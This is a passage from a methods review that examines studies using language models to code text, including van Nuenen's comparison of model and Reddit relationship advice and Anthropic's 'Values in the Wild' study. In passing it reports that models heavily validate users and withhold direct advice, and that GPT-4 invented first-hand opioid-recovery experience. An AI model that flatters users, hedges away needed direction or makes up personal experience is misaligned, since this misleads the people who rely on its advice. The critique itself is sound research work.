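The last measure uses a four-level scale, from highest to lowest: explicit permission ("you can leave"), conditional permission ("if he doesn't change, consider leaving"), affirmation of a value ("you deserve better") and empathy ("that sounds really hard"). The first two levels count as action and the other two as validation.

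Word counts are perfectly repeatable, but Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that mechanical rules like these usually capture a concept less well than a reader would. For example, "Communicate your decision, leave tonight and stay with a friend" advises leaving, but its leave ratio is only 0.33 because it contains one leave word and two stay words ("communicate" and "stay"). The ratio is 1 for "Don't leave him over this," which advises staying.

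These errors might cancel out over thousands of replies, but only if they are equally common on both sides, which seems doubtful. A long reply that lists several options will contain words like "communicate" and "compromise" even if it ends by recommending a break-up, whereas a short comment may contain only "leave".

The action-to-validation ratio has a more serious weakness. Models' replies contained empathy phrases at more than 100 times the forum's rate, and van Nuenen acknowledges that this is the main reason the ratio flips. A reply with four sympathetic phrases and one clear permission to leave would score 1:4, which is about the models' average. *FIGS* (2026), a test for flattery in longer conversations, raises a similar objection to an earlier benchmark. That benchmark's validation score flags any acknowledgement of feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply.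 The ratio is good evidence that models console people far more than the forum does. To show that models also withhold permission, the study would need to report the rate of permission phrases separately.

### One pair of replies, coded and counted

One of the posts the forum largely agreed on is about a woman with an older partner, whose visa seems to depend on the relationship. The table gives a first coding of the published excerpts from the two replies.

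| Source | Passage | Code | What the passage takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | "Break up with him." | Directing her to leave | A stranger may decide this from one account |
| Reddit | "He is manipulative." | Judging the partner | His motives are clear from her description |
| Reddit | "His visa is his responsibility" | Releasing her from a duty | An adult's legal status is not his partner's burden |
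| Reddit | "You can and should." | Permitting and obliging | She needs permission, and leaving is right |
| GPT-4.1-nano | "Thank you for sharing" | Thanking her | Disclosure deserves praise |
| GPT-4.1-nano | "it's understandable that you're feeling conflicted" | Validating her feelings | Her mixed feelings come first |
| GPT-4.1-nano | "It's normal for couples to have disagreements" | Normalising the conflict | This is a disagreement between equals |
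| GPT-4.1-nano | "fundamentally incompatible" | Describing a mismatch | Neither partner is to blame |

The last two rows reveal more about norms than the polite opening does. The model's reply describes the trouble as a difference in values, which excludes the possibility that one partner wronged the other. The excerpt ends before any recommendation, so it doesn't show whether the model went on to suggest leaving.

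The word lists produce odd results for the same comment. Its leave ratio is 1, but one of its two leave words comes from the remark that the partner has made her feel she "can't leave him". It has no certainty ratio because it contains neither hedges nor words like "definitely", although "Break up with him" sounds certain. The program also classes "can" with "might" as a marker of possibility, so the "can" in "You can and should" lowers the modal ratio even though it expresses permission.

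The permission scale does worse. Van Nuenen publishes phrases for only two of its four levels, and "You can and should" matches none of the phrases that permit action. "You deserve your own, away from him" matches a validation phrase, so by the published lists this very direct comment offers validation but no permission. The permission list also misses "You are allowed to have friends", from the comment about the controlling husband, because it contains only "you're allowed to". The full program may handle such variants, but if it doesn't, it will miss some of the clearest examples of permission.

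### The posts on which the forum agreed

van Nuenen puts most weight on 153 posts in which at least 70% of the qualifying comments used leave-oriented language. Many describe abuse, infidelity or threats. The argument is that if models were cautious only because the facts were unclear, their advice should move closer to the forum's when the case is clear. Instead the gap widened, which van Nuenen interprets as a fixed ceiling on how directive the models' advice can be.

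| Leave ratio | Reddit | Gemini | DeepSeek | Ministral | GPT-4.1-nano | Mean of models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11,565 posts | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 153 high-consensus posts | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 891 posts that all four models labelled as harm | 0.64 | – | – | – | – | 0.39 | 0.25 |

All four models' ratios rose on the high-consensus posts, by between 0.14 and 0.20, whereas a fixed ceiling would suggest that they'd stay flat. The models' mean ratio was about half the forum's, both on all posts and on the high-consensus ones. But the gap widens if we convert the averages into leave words per stay word, which rose from roughly 1.4 to 6.7 for the forum and from 0.4 to 0.9 for the models. So the evidence for a widening gap depends partly on the scale.

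The gap also depends on how the posts were selected. Posts qualified because people had written "leave" in the comments, and the top comment was usually one of those comments, so a high human score was nearly guaranteed. Selecting the posts on which the models used the most leave words would sharply raise the models' average and probably shrink the gap, even with the same advice from both.

When the study varies the 70% threshold, the reported gap grows from 0.17 at 50% to 0.22 at 60%, 0.30 at 70%, and 0.34 at 80% and 90%. The gap is therefore not specific to the 70% threshold, but this check doesn't address the selection problem, because a higher threshold selects even more strongly for human leave words. The 0.30 gap is also hard to reconcile with the published ratios, which give a mean gap of 0.41 at that threshold. Only the difference from Gemini, the closest model, is 0.30.

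The 891 posts in the last row of the table provide a fairer test because they were selected using the models' own labels, not the commenters' advice. The gap on these posts was 0.25, slightly smaller than on all posts. This still supports the more modest half of the argument, that even when all four models classified a situation as harmful, their advice contained far fewer leave words than the forum's. But it gives no sign that the gap widens when harm is clear.

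van Nuenen anticipates part of this criticism. Controlling behaviour makes up 28% of the high-consensus posts but only 8% of all posts, while family conflicts and cultural differences are rarer there than elsewhere. The forum seems to agree most readily about stories it has heard many times, which are not necessarily the most serious ones. The study accepts that the widening gap reflects this certainty as well as the models' caution. It also concedes that cheaper models may lack the ability to give more specific advice, although the gap in leave language shrank by 38% when the prompt asked for a reply in the forum's style.

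### What two coders checked

To test the word lists, two coders read 50 pairs of replies and judged which reply in each pair was more certain, which was more in favour of leaving and which used more therapeutic language. They could also answer that the two were equal or that the question didn't apply. They agreed on the direction in 24 of 25 cases for certainty, 20 of 20 for leaving and 44 of 44 for therapeutic language.

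These figures include only the pairs in which both coders saw a clear difference. For leaving, that was 20 of 50 pairs; in the other 30, at least one coder saw no clear difference or skipped the question. The pairs came from subjects such as infidelity and controlling behaviour, where the contrast should be easiest to see. Van Nuenen attributes the remaining disagreements to different thresholds, with one coder requiring a larger difference than the other. That is plausible, but two coders need to share a threshold before they can say how often something occurs.

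In all 44 therapeutic cases, both coders chose the model's reply. Kappa is therefore undefined for these cases, as it was for hedges in the refusals, where no coder found any. The coders could probably also tell which reply came from a model, because people on Reddit rarely begin by thanking the poster for their honesty.

More importantly, as with the bedtime stories, agreement between readers doesn't show that the word lists' results match any reader's judgments. The coders in this study found human replies more in favour of leaving in 76% of comparisons, which supports the overall direction. There is much weaker support for the sizes of the differences, including the claim that models recommend leaving about half as often as humans do.

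### Six models, four models and 70 kinds of problem

Before comparing the advice, van Nuenen sorted the posts by problem. Six models read posts one at a time and either chose an existing label or proposed a new one, which produced 930 labels. Claude Sonnet 4 merged these into 70. The four models that wrote the advice then applied the 70 labels to all 11,565 posts, and all four chose the same main label for 17.8% of them, or about 2,060. The article first gives this percentage just after introducing the six models, but its results and appendix show that only four did the final labeling.

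The study treats disagreement among the models as data. In one post, a 19-year-old with severe anxiety about large groups has a boyfriend who calls weekends with his family "non-negotiable". GPT-4.1-nano labelled this a boundary violation. The other three models chose unequal effort, a family's disapproval of a partner, and family conflict. The top comment began "Girl run!!!" On this reading, the models disagree about whether the boyfriend is doing harm or the couple have an ordinary problem, and their disagreement indicates that the norm is contested.

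Still, 17.8% is less dramatic than it sounds. If four coders each independently picked the most obvious label 65% of the time, all four would pick it in about 18% of cases (0.65⁴). In an earlier study, four people sorting refusals agreed unanimously on only 27% of them. Many of the 70 labels also overlap, and merging the 930 differently would have changed the percentage. For a study of norms, the important number is how many splits fall between harm and friction rather than between two kinds of friction. Van Nuenen reports that disagreements were concentrated between harm and friction but gives no count.

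There is some evidence that disagreement between models can help identify texts that people also disagree about. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models and three doctoral students apply the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. They scored disagreement among the models from 0, when all gave the same label, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the seven studies that people coded more consistently, the models' average score was 0.075 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided them.

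The same experiment shows why a split may have nothing to do with norms. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale corrected for chance. Much of the earlier disagreement had therefore come from the instructions. Two small models did worse with the longer codebook. Nakamura and colleagues advise leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, because its disagreement may only reflect limited ability.

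Nobody ran that check on the relationship posts, so when models disagree about the anxious woman's boyfriend, the cause could be a contested norm, two overlapping labels or a weak model. A few people could label a sample of the posts as harm, friction or unclear. If they disagreed with each other about the same posts as the models did, a contested norm would become a much more likely explanation.

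Unanimous judgments also need checking. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that model judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, which can hide differences of opinion on subjective questions. Four models may all call a case harmful because they learned from similar text, just as human analysts can share an assumption that none of them notices.

### Different people, different baselines

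Part of the finding that models are more cautious than people holds up with a different method. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge replies from eight models and from people to 3,027 open-ended personal questions. Models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies and people in 22%. The advice went no further than coping, reflecting or talking in 53% of models' replies and 17% of people's. Three annotators labeled samples for each measure, and GPT-4o's agreement with their majority label had a kappa of at least 0.65. The difference in advice is therefore unlikely to be just a side effect of counting "communicate" as a stay word.

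*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes model judges that marked human replies as validating the person who asked when they had validated someone else in the story. A comment such as "your girlfriend has every right to be angry" could cause this mistake. Correcting it would lower the figure for validation in human replies and widen the gap between human and model replies.

The larger worry is Reddit itself. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Reddit users' votes favour informality and jokes, which other groups of raters tend to dislike. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) consider the site a flawed baseline for flattery because arguing is normal there. They instead recruited people to act as advisers and had participants discuss how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to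 charity, either with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant given similar instructions.

ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed the other person's plans in 87% of conversations and human advisers did so in 47%, so the model validated people more than humans did with this baseline too. But it was not more reluctant to direct people, since it suggested a specific amount in 63.9% of conversations, compared with 33.3% for human advisers. A charity donation is a much easier subject than an abusive partner, the model is newer, and the human advisers wrote only 65 words on average to the model's 525. Even so, the result suggests that models seemed reluctant to tell people what to do partly because they were compared with r/relationship_advice.

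*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) judges advice by whether it serves the asker's goal, rather than by comparing it with a person's answer. In one case, a parent of two who fights with their partner every day asks whether to try therapy or separate. A good reply has to offer criteria for deciding, such as whether there is abuse and whether both partners are willing to work on the relationship. "Only you can decide" fails this test, and a bare "leave him" should fail too, though it might get many votes on the forum.

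### Inferring norms from high and low ratings

van Nuenen compares the models only with top comments, so the study can't show whether voters prefer blunt advice or whether most commenters are blunt anyway. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, used both ends of the scale. They took 50 posts from five Reddit forums about recovery from opioid use, choosing posts whose comments had received very different scores, and extracted the highest- and lowest-rated relevant comment from each. Two coders independently wrote down why the community might have preferred one to the other. A third coder reviewed their lists, and the three agreed on a final set of implicit norms.

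In one example, a poster asks whether anyone regrets taking methadone, a medicine for opioid addiction. The highly rated reply describes how it helped the writer rebuild their life after homelessness, while the low-rated one calls it the "biggest mistake of my life". The coders inferred from this pair that good support shares experience, gives hope and doesn't stigmatise treatment. The team added norms from the forums' written rules and 61 earlier articles, then had Llama 3 70B judge replies that GPT-4, now an old model, wrote to posts from the same forums.

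One of the recovery forums' norms was to avoid prescriptive guidance, and about 35% of GPT-4's replies broke it. The judge was only moderately accurate on this norm, and it sometimes counted a reply as a violation for repeating the poster's own dose. Even so, a cautious reply that satisfies this norm could violate the norm on r/relationship_advice. The recovery forums do accept some direct advice. For example, a highly rated comment about drug tests includes the instruction "Do not mention Methadone". Their norm mainly covers doses and treatment plans, where a stranger's instruction could be dangerous.

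The study also shows that following a community's norm isn't always good. These forums welcome people sharing personal experience, and by the judge's count 30% of GPT-4's replies shared some. The model has never taken opioids, so it made up any such experience, including the claim "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself" (subs are Suboxone, another medicine for opioid addiction).

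The coders knew which comment had won before they explained why, and it's easy to find a reason once the result is known. A comment may also score well because it is funny or because many people happened to see it. Mittal and colleagues reduced differences in visibility by choosing comments posted at around the same time. New coders could test the list of norms by using it to predict the winner in 50 new pairs with the scores hidden. If they did little better than chance, the list would reflect the original coders' views more than the forums' norms.

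## Values in 308,210 Claude conversations, extracted by Claude

In all the studies described so far, researchers collected the answers themselves, so their choice of prompts could explain part of any theme. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead used conversations that people had already had with Claude for their own purposes. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models select the texts, code them and propose names for the groups of codes, and nobody read the conversations.

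This allowed open coding on a scale no human team could match. But it also meant that no one, including the researchers, could compare a code in the main sample with the passage it came from.

### From conversations to labels

The researchers randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, used a four-level scale to rate how much subjective judgment each conversation required. A question about the chemical formula for photosynthesis would get the lowest rating, and a question about whether the user would be happier on a rural homestead than in a city tech job would get the highest. The researchers kept the conversations in the top two levels, which left 308,210 (44%).

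The filter selects the relevant texts, as a researcher otherwise would, and it keeps more than one might expect. The third level includes questions about travel plans and software design. In a demonstration on public data, the filter kept a conversation in which the user only wanted shorter product titles for plastic chilies and fake cakes. But it removes most factual explanations, although these can also contain unstated norms. For instance, an answer about the symptoms of diabetes may rest on the assumption that responsible people watch their weight.

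Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that the assistant showed in each remaining conversation. The extraction prompt covered user values that the assistant endorses and helps the user achieve, values that the assistant promotes through its own choices and framing, considerations that the user hadn't mentioned, and what the assistant's choices imply when it reframes or redirects a request. The model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, then either labels of one to four words each or "none".

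Much of this is latent coding, in which the coder infers values that the response need not mention. In an example from the study, a user complains that their job doesn't match their role. The coder can infer "personal agency" if the assistant suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if it suggests using the situation to learn new skills.

In another demonstration, a user asks for proof that foreign exchange trading is haram, or forbidden in Islam. The assistant sets out both sides and recommends consulting a scholar, and responds similarly when the user insists. Claude's labels were "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". These are reasonable, though another coder might have noted that the assistant didn't provide the one-sided argument the user asked for.

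| Stage | In *Values in the Wild* | In manual coding |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting texts | Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps conversations that need judgment | The researcher decides which texts bear on the question |
| Open coding | Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels each conversation as a whole | The coder labels passages and compares them with earlier ones |
| Rare codes | The system drops labels found in only one or a few conversations | The analyst keeps exceptions and tries to explain them |
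| Grouping | An algorithm groups labels with similar wording | The analyst groups codes and rereads their passages |
| Naming | Claude proposes names and the researchers edit them | The analyst defines each theme |
| Checking | Six people review labels for 80 other conversations | A second coder works independently, or the analyst returns to the data |

During open coding, Claude couldn't follow Glaser's rule of comparing incidents, because it coded each conversation separately, without seeing the labels it had already used. As a result, "technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision" are all common labels, and nobody can tell whether they mark different things. Nobody can tell which sentence led to "transparency" either, because each label applies to a whole conversation.

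### How 3,307 labels became five groups

The final list had 3,307 labels for Claude's values. To group them, the researchers turned each label into an embedding and applied k-means clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups by their distance from each group's centre. A Claude model suggested broader categories, merged duplicates, assigned each label to a category and rewrote the category names to fit their contents. The researchers then reviewed every group and rewrote unclear, wordy or inaccurate names and descriptions.

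Huang and colleagues decided in advance that the hierarchy would have four levels, with five groups at the top. They set the size of the levels in between with a formula that shrinks the list by the same proportion each time:

nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

Here nₗ is the number of groups at one level, n_base is the 3,307 labels, n_top is 5 and L is 4. The proportion is the cube root of 5/3,307, or about 0.115, so the targets are roughly 380, 44 and 5 groups. The actual numbers were 266, 26 and 5, perhaps because merging duplicates removed some groups. Because n_top is a chosen setting, the number of top-level groups is not a finding about Claude.

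| Group | Share of all values found | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality and getting things done |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Rigor, logic and sound knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, boundaries and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Authenticity, autonomy and growth |

The algorithm compared only the labels, not the conversations behind them, so it couldn't detect when one label covered quite different things. For example, users' most common value was "authenticity", which appeared most often in tasks involving writing marketing content, writing fiction and advancing a career. The word may mean something quite different for an advertisement than for a fictional character.

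The five groups are also closer to what Braun and Clarke call topic summaries than to themes. "Protective values" contains labels about safety and boundaries, but readers can't tell from the group whom Claude's answers protect or who is worse off as a result.

### The most common values, and the rare refusals

Claude found at least one value in 98.6% of the conversations and an average of four in each. The most common were "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%), "transparency" (17.4%), "clarity" (16.6%) and "thoroughness" (14.3%). These five labels made up almost 24% of all the values found, while three-quarters of the labels each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

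Claude also classified, using a separate prompt, how the assistant had responded to the user's values. The assistant strongly supported them in 28.2% of conversations and mildly supported them in 14.5%. It strongly resisted them in 3.0%, mostly when users wanted explicit or harmful content. In those conversations, users disproportionately expressed values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", and the assistant expressed values such as "ethical boundaries". Refusals were far more common in Li's study, which used harmful requests.

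The 3.0% rate for strong resistance may be too low. Under the prompt's definition, strong resistance includes any conversation in which the assistant refuses a request or declines to answer at any point. In the conversation about foreign exchange trading, the assistant twice declined to take a position, yet the model coder chose "neutral acknowledgment". One example can't show how common this is. Reviewers accepted 90% of the response labels they checked, but in a test of 80 conversations, a category with a rate of 3% would come up only two or three times, too few to measure the coder's accuracy on it.

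Huang and colleagues also ran a version of the extraction prompt that counted only values Claude stated outright. Ethical and epistemic values, such as "harm prevention" and "intellectual honesty", were much more prominent in these results. Claude stated its values more often when it was resisting or reframing what the user wanted.

### Values tied to tasks

Some values were much more common in certain tasks. Relationship advice brought out "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect", and discussions of technology ethics brought out "human agency". To measure these links, Huang and colleagues used the adjusted residual:

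r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p_value)(1 − p_task))

O is how often a value and a task occurred together, and E is how often they would have if they were unrelated. The two proportions are the overall shares of the value and the task. For "historical accuracy" and the analysis of controversial historical events, r was 24.55, which means that O was that many standard deviations above E. The threshold for significance was 4.33, which is strict because the researchers were testing 3,307 values at once.

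The study also treats a larger residual as a stronger association, which is less safe because the residual also grows with the amount of data. If 1% of 10,000 conversations are about history and 2% show a certain value, chance would produce two conversations with both. If there are 20, the residual is about 12.9. With ten times as many conversations and the same rates, it is about 40.9. Huang and colleagues preferred the residual to raw percentages, which ignore how common a value is in general, and to odds ratios, which are unstable for rare values. Reporting the observed and expected counts as well would have let readers judge the size of each link.

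The coder's choice of words may also explain part of the association. If Claude gets a date right in a conversation about a war, a coder may write "historical accuracy", but might call the same care "technical precision" in a conversation about software. Huang and colleagues point out that autonomy appears as "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "team autonomy" at work and "learner autonomy" in education, and they take this as evidence that values depend on context. They may be right, but a label that names its own context will be tied to that context whatever the assistant does. "Healthy boundaries" is better evidence because a coder could use the phrase for many kinds of advice, though it doesn't specify which boundaries the advice treated as healthy.

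### What the 98.8% measures

The extracted values matched human reviewers' judgment in 98.8% of cases, which is the study's main evidence that the coding is accurate. Because nobody could read the main sample, six annotators reviewed 80 other conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They considered which values they would have named and checked whether Claude's labels covered them well. They also judged whether Claude's reasoning made sense and whether it inferred too much or too little.

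The result corresponds to 79 of 80 conversations, with a standard 95% interval from about 93% to almost 100%. The sample's source is a bigger concern than its size. People who submit feedback often have something to praise or complain about, so their conversations may be easier to code than ordinary ones.

Reviewers are also more likely to approve a label than to choose the same one independently. If a model coder labelled the invented answer about the colleague who presented someone else's analysis as her own "empathy", "professionalism" and "constructive communication", most reviewers would probably approve. But a person starting without any labels might write "harmony", "patience" and "self-protection". All six labels are defensible, yet the two sets have none in common. Reviewers withhold approval only when a label is clearly wrong or an important value is missing, whereas independent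 coding reveals every case in which two coders would have chosen differently.

Seeing the labels can also influence reviewers, because professionalism is easy to find in an answer once someone has suggested it. Asking the annotators to think of their own values was a sensible precaution, but readers can't tell how well it worked without a record of those values. Vague labels are also easier to accept, since a reviewer could agree to "helpfulness" for almost any conversation.

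Huang and colleagues argue, reasonably, that nobody should expect a person to produce exactly the same words as a model. They list as a limitation that they didn't test agreement between the reviewers.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, give an idea of what independent coding might have shown. They reduced the taxonomy to 48 moral values and had Gemini 2.5 Flash assign up to five to each of many short explanations of who was at fault in a personal dispute. One of them independently coded 100 of the explanations. They then compared the two sets of labels by dividing the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels across both sets. If two coders each choose five labels and share three, the score is 3/7, or 0.43. If they share four, it is 4/6, or 0.67.

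The average score was 0.53 between Gemini and the human coder and 0.55 between Gemini and GPT-5. When Gemini repeated its own coding, the score was only 0.64. When two models explained the same verdict in different words, Gemini's labels for the two explanations had an average overlap of 0.42 to 0.48. Different coders' labels for the same text therefore overlapped only slightly more than one coder's labels for two different texts.

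These coders also chose from a fixed list, so they would probably have agreed less with thousands of possible labels. The texts and models differ from Huang's, but the 98.8% and the 0.53 are compatible, because Claude's labels may rarely be wrong even if another careful coder would have produced a noticeably different list. That is a small problem for a catalogue of values that can appear in Claude's answers, but a larger one for the claim that "professionalism" appears in 22.9% of conversations and "accuracy" in 5.3%, because those figures depend on which acceptable label the coder chose.

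### Claude as its own coder

Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness because its training emphasises it. They also suggest that a Claude model may understand the principles behind another Claude model's answers better than an outsider would. They say their prompts don't identify the assistant as Claude, although a model could often guess. The extraction prompt doesn't name Claude, but the prompt for the subjectivity filter does.

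Shared training could make the coder better at recognising what Anthropic intended an answer to convey. But the coder may also miss unstated norms, because it may treat an assumption built into both models as common sense.

Even without any such bias, the extraction prompt may have encouraged the label "helpfulness", since it begins with a question about where the assistant helps users achieve what they value. Yet the label appears in only 23.4% of conversations, though Claude presumably tried to help in nearly all of them. The coder applied it to the shortening of product titles but not to the answer about foreign exchange trading. The percentage may therefore reflect how often the coder considered helpfulness worth mentioning. Huang and colleagues discussed leaving out such baseline values, but kept them because they make up a large part of what Claude expresses. To separate Claude's behaviour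 from the coder's habits, researchers could ask people and another company's model to code the same public conversations without seeing Claude's labels.

Comparisons between Claude and its users are also weakened because the coder looked for both implicit and explicit values in Claude's messages but, for privacy reasons, only explicit ones in users' messages. It found no user values in 54.9% of conversations. With the separate prompt about how Claude responded, which also allowed strongly implied values, it found none in only 35.7%. So in at least 19% of conversations, the coder found user values with one prompt but not the other.

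This affects the study's figures for mirroring, in which Claude and the user express the same value. The researchers found mirroring in about 20% of supportive responses. But if a user obviously wants a quick solution without saying so, and Claude provides one, the coder can record "efficiency" for Claude and nothing for the user, so the value looks like Claude's own contribution. The asymmetry also makes it hard to interpret the finding that users' values were more varied than Claude's.

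The labels were in English even when the conversations weren't, which the researchers say may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives. A short label can also leave out the disputed part of a norm. "Cultural appreciation" would fit the story about the kolam, but it would omit the link between a floor drawing and a woman's education.

To see whether the results held for other models, the researchers compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared eight of its ten most common values with 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus seemed more opinionated, showing strong support in 43.8% of conversations and strong resistance in 9.5%. Because people used Opus for different things, the researchers also compared the models on similar tasks and concluded that the difference persisted.

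The figures support this only in part. In creative writing, Opus showed more strong support (58.7%, against about 40% in the main sample) but slightly less strong resistance (7.9% against 9.4%). In software development, it showed no strong resistance. The higher overall rate of resistance may therefore come from what people asked Opus to do. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all three samples, the comparison can't resolve the concern about Claude coding Claude.

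### Conversations that outsiders can't read

Huang and colleagues published their prompts and the taxonomy, including how often each value occurred. Anyone can regroup the 3,307 labels, choose a different number of top-level groups and see how the shares change. But outsiders can't check whether a conversation labelled "transparency" was transparent, because the conversations, unlike the 72 answers from Yuan and colleagues, were not released.

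Anthropic has since given outsiders limited access to its data. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR wrote their own questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only totals and descriptions of categories. They could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and read the texts to check the answers, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations.

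This is relevant to the 98.8%, which also came from checking one set of conversations and applying the result to another. So rerunning Huang's prompts on public data would be useful, but it couldn't settle how well they worked on the original sample.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) advises readers to treat category names as interpretations and warns that two runs of the tool will group the same data differently. If a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will supply one even when there is little evidence. The extraction prompt in *Values in the Wild* allowed the answer "none", but Claude gave it in only 1.4% of conversations. The appendix recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended groups for explaining what each category contains. By that standard, the 3,307 labels are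 a good source of codes but don't reliably show how common each value is.

### What later studies changed

Anthropic's follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), turned the original open codes into a codebook. Researchers merged the 3,307 labels by hand into 339 and had Claude mark each one as present or absent in 309,815 conversations. Using a fixed list largely prevents the coder from giving several names to the same value, but it also prevents the coder from recording values that aren't on the list. The conversations were divided evenly among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and among 20 languages. The Decoder, a technology news site, dates them to two weeks in May 2026.

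The researchers then grouped values that tended to occur together into four axes, including warmth versus rigor and deference versus caution. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's values, they found that Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth. The largest of these leanings was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the four axes together captured only 15% of the variation between conversations. The researchers note that the results match what users and Anthropic's staff say about the models. This gives the method some support, though many of those impressions come from people who already knew how Anthropic describes each model.

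Claude's answers leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. Polite language was one sign of warmth, but a form of address that sounds warm in English may be ordinary politeness in Hindi. The difference could therefore come partly from how the coder interprets each language. Native speakers, like the annotators in *TALES*, could test this by coding a sample of conversations that users had agreed to share.

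Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who work outside Anthropic, applied the taxonomy to models from other companies. Two researchers and three models first sorted its roughly 270 mid-sized groups into moral, epistemic, aesthetic and instrumental values. At least four of the five classified 110 groups as moral, and further trials and merging reduced these to 48.

With the shorter list, Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied debates about 1,000 disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". Personal autonomy and honest communication appeared more often in GPT-4.1's explanations, and empathetic dialogue appeared more often in those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They released their data, so other researchers can check these labels against the text. Their list came from conversations with Claude, as they point out, so it would omit any value that Claude never expressed, even one that appeared often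 in GPT-4.1's explanations.

Other researchers have used the work to study how training affects a model's values. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reuses much of the extraction prompt, but with a fixed list of values, to examine models after researchers had instilled particular values in them. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) adapts the 266 groups and defines a value as something that selects an action in a given situation. Under that definition, two values conflict only if they recommend different actions. A taxonomy built from the adapted set was better at predicting how training on one value would affect others than a taxonomy built from 66 values in Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

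That definition is stricter than the one in *Values in the Wild*, where a label only had to describe a consideration behind an answer. It would also be a useful test of the original labels. If a coder can't describe an answer that "professionalism" would rule out in a particular conversation, the label reveals very little about the norms behind Claude's answer.

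## Whether a language model can do the coding

Many of these studies used language models as coders because they can label more text than any team has time to read. GPT-5.5 coded the refusals, and Claude coded the stories about older people and the 308,210 conversations. How much to trust these labels depends on whether a model gives the same ones twice, whether a careful person would agree with them, and how the remaining errors affect a study's conclusions. Most direct tests of model coders used interviews and survey answers from people, so their results apply only partly to model-generated text.

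### One interview, analysed six times

In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced, analyse an interview with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment. Each model analysed the transcript six times, which gave 15 pairs of runs to compare. Average kappa between runs was 0.91 for Gemini, 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Claude, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement.

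The themes were less stable than this suggests. Jain and colleagues treated two themes as the same if their descriptions had similar embeddings, and kept those that appeared in at least three of the six runs. Of the six themes kept for Gemini, two appeared in five runs, one in four, and the other three in only three runs. The lower end of this range is 50% because the rule dropped any rarer themes.

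The runs can agree closely overall even if some themes appear in only some of them. All six runs covered the same interview, so they dealt with the same subjects in similar words. But one run might make the therapist's use of Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a set of parts, its own theme, while another includes it in a theme about combining therapies. The two runs would look very similar overall, but a count of recurring themes would record Internal Family Systems as missing from the second.

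The two results can't come from the same matching of themes, though, so the 0.91 must come from a looser comparison. Two runs agree about a theme if both have it or both lack it. A theme found in five of the six runs produces agreement in 10 of the 15 pairs, a theme found in four produces it in 7, and a theme found in three produces it in 6. For Gemini's six themes, that is 10 + 10 + 7 + 6 + 6 + 6, or 45 of 90 comparisons. Raw agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is never higher than raw agreement. Including the rarer themes wouldn't raise kappa to 0.91, because even a theme found in a single run produces agreement in only 10 of 15 pairs.

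The recurrence of themes is the more useful result for someone planning a study. A researcher who ran Gemini only once would have had an even chance of missing each of the three least stable themes. Running the model several times shows which themes are unstable, but not whether the themes are any good. Jain and colleagues had no human analysis of the interview for comparison, and a model that overlooked the same norm in all six runs would look perfectly reliable.

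### Three models with one codebook

A fixed codebook should make coding more repeatable, since the coder no longer decides how to divide up the material. For *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) wrote codebooks for 756 students' survey answers about how they used AI in a mechanics course. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then independently coded every answer.

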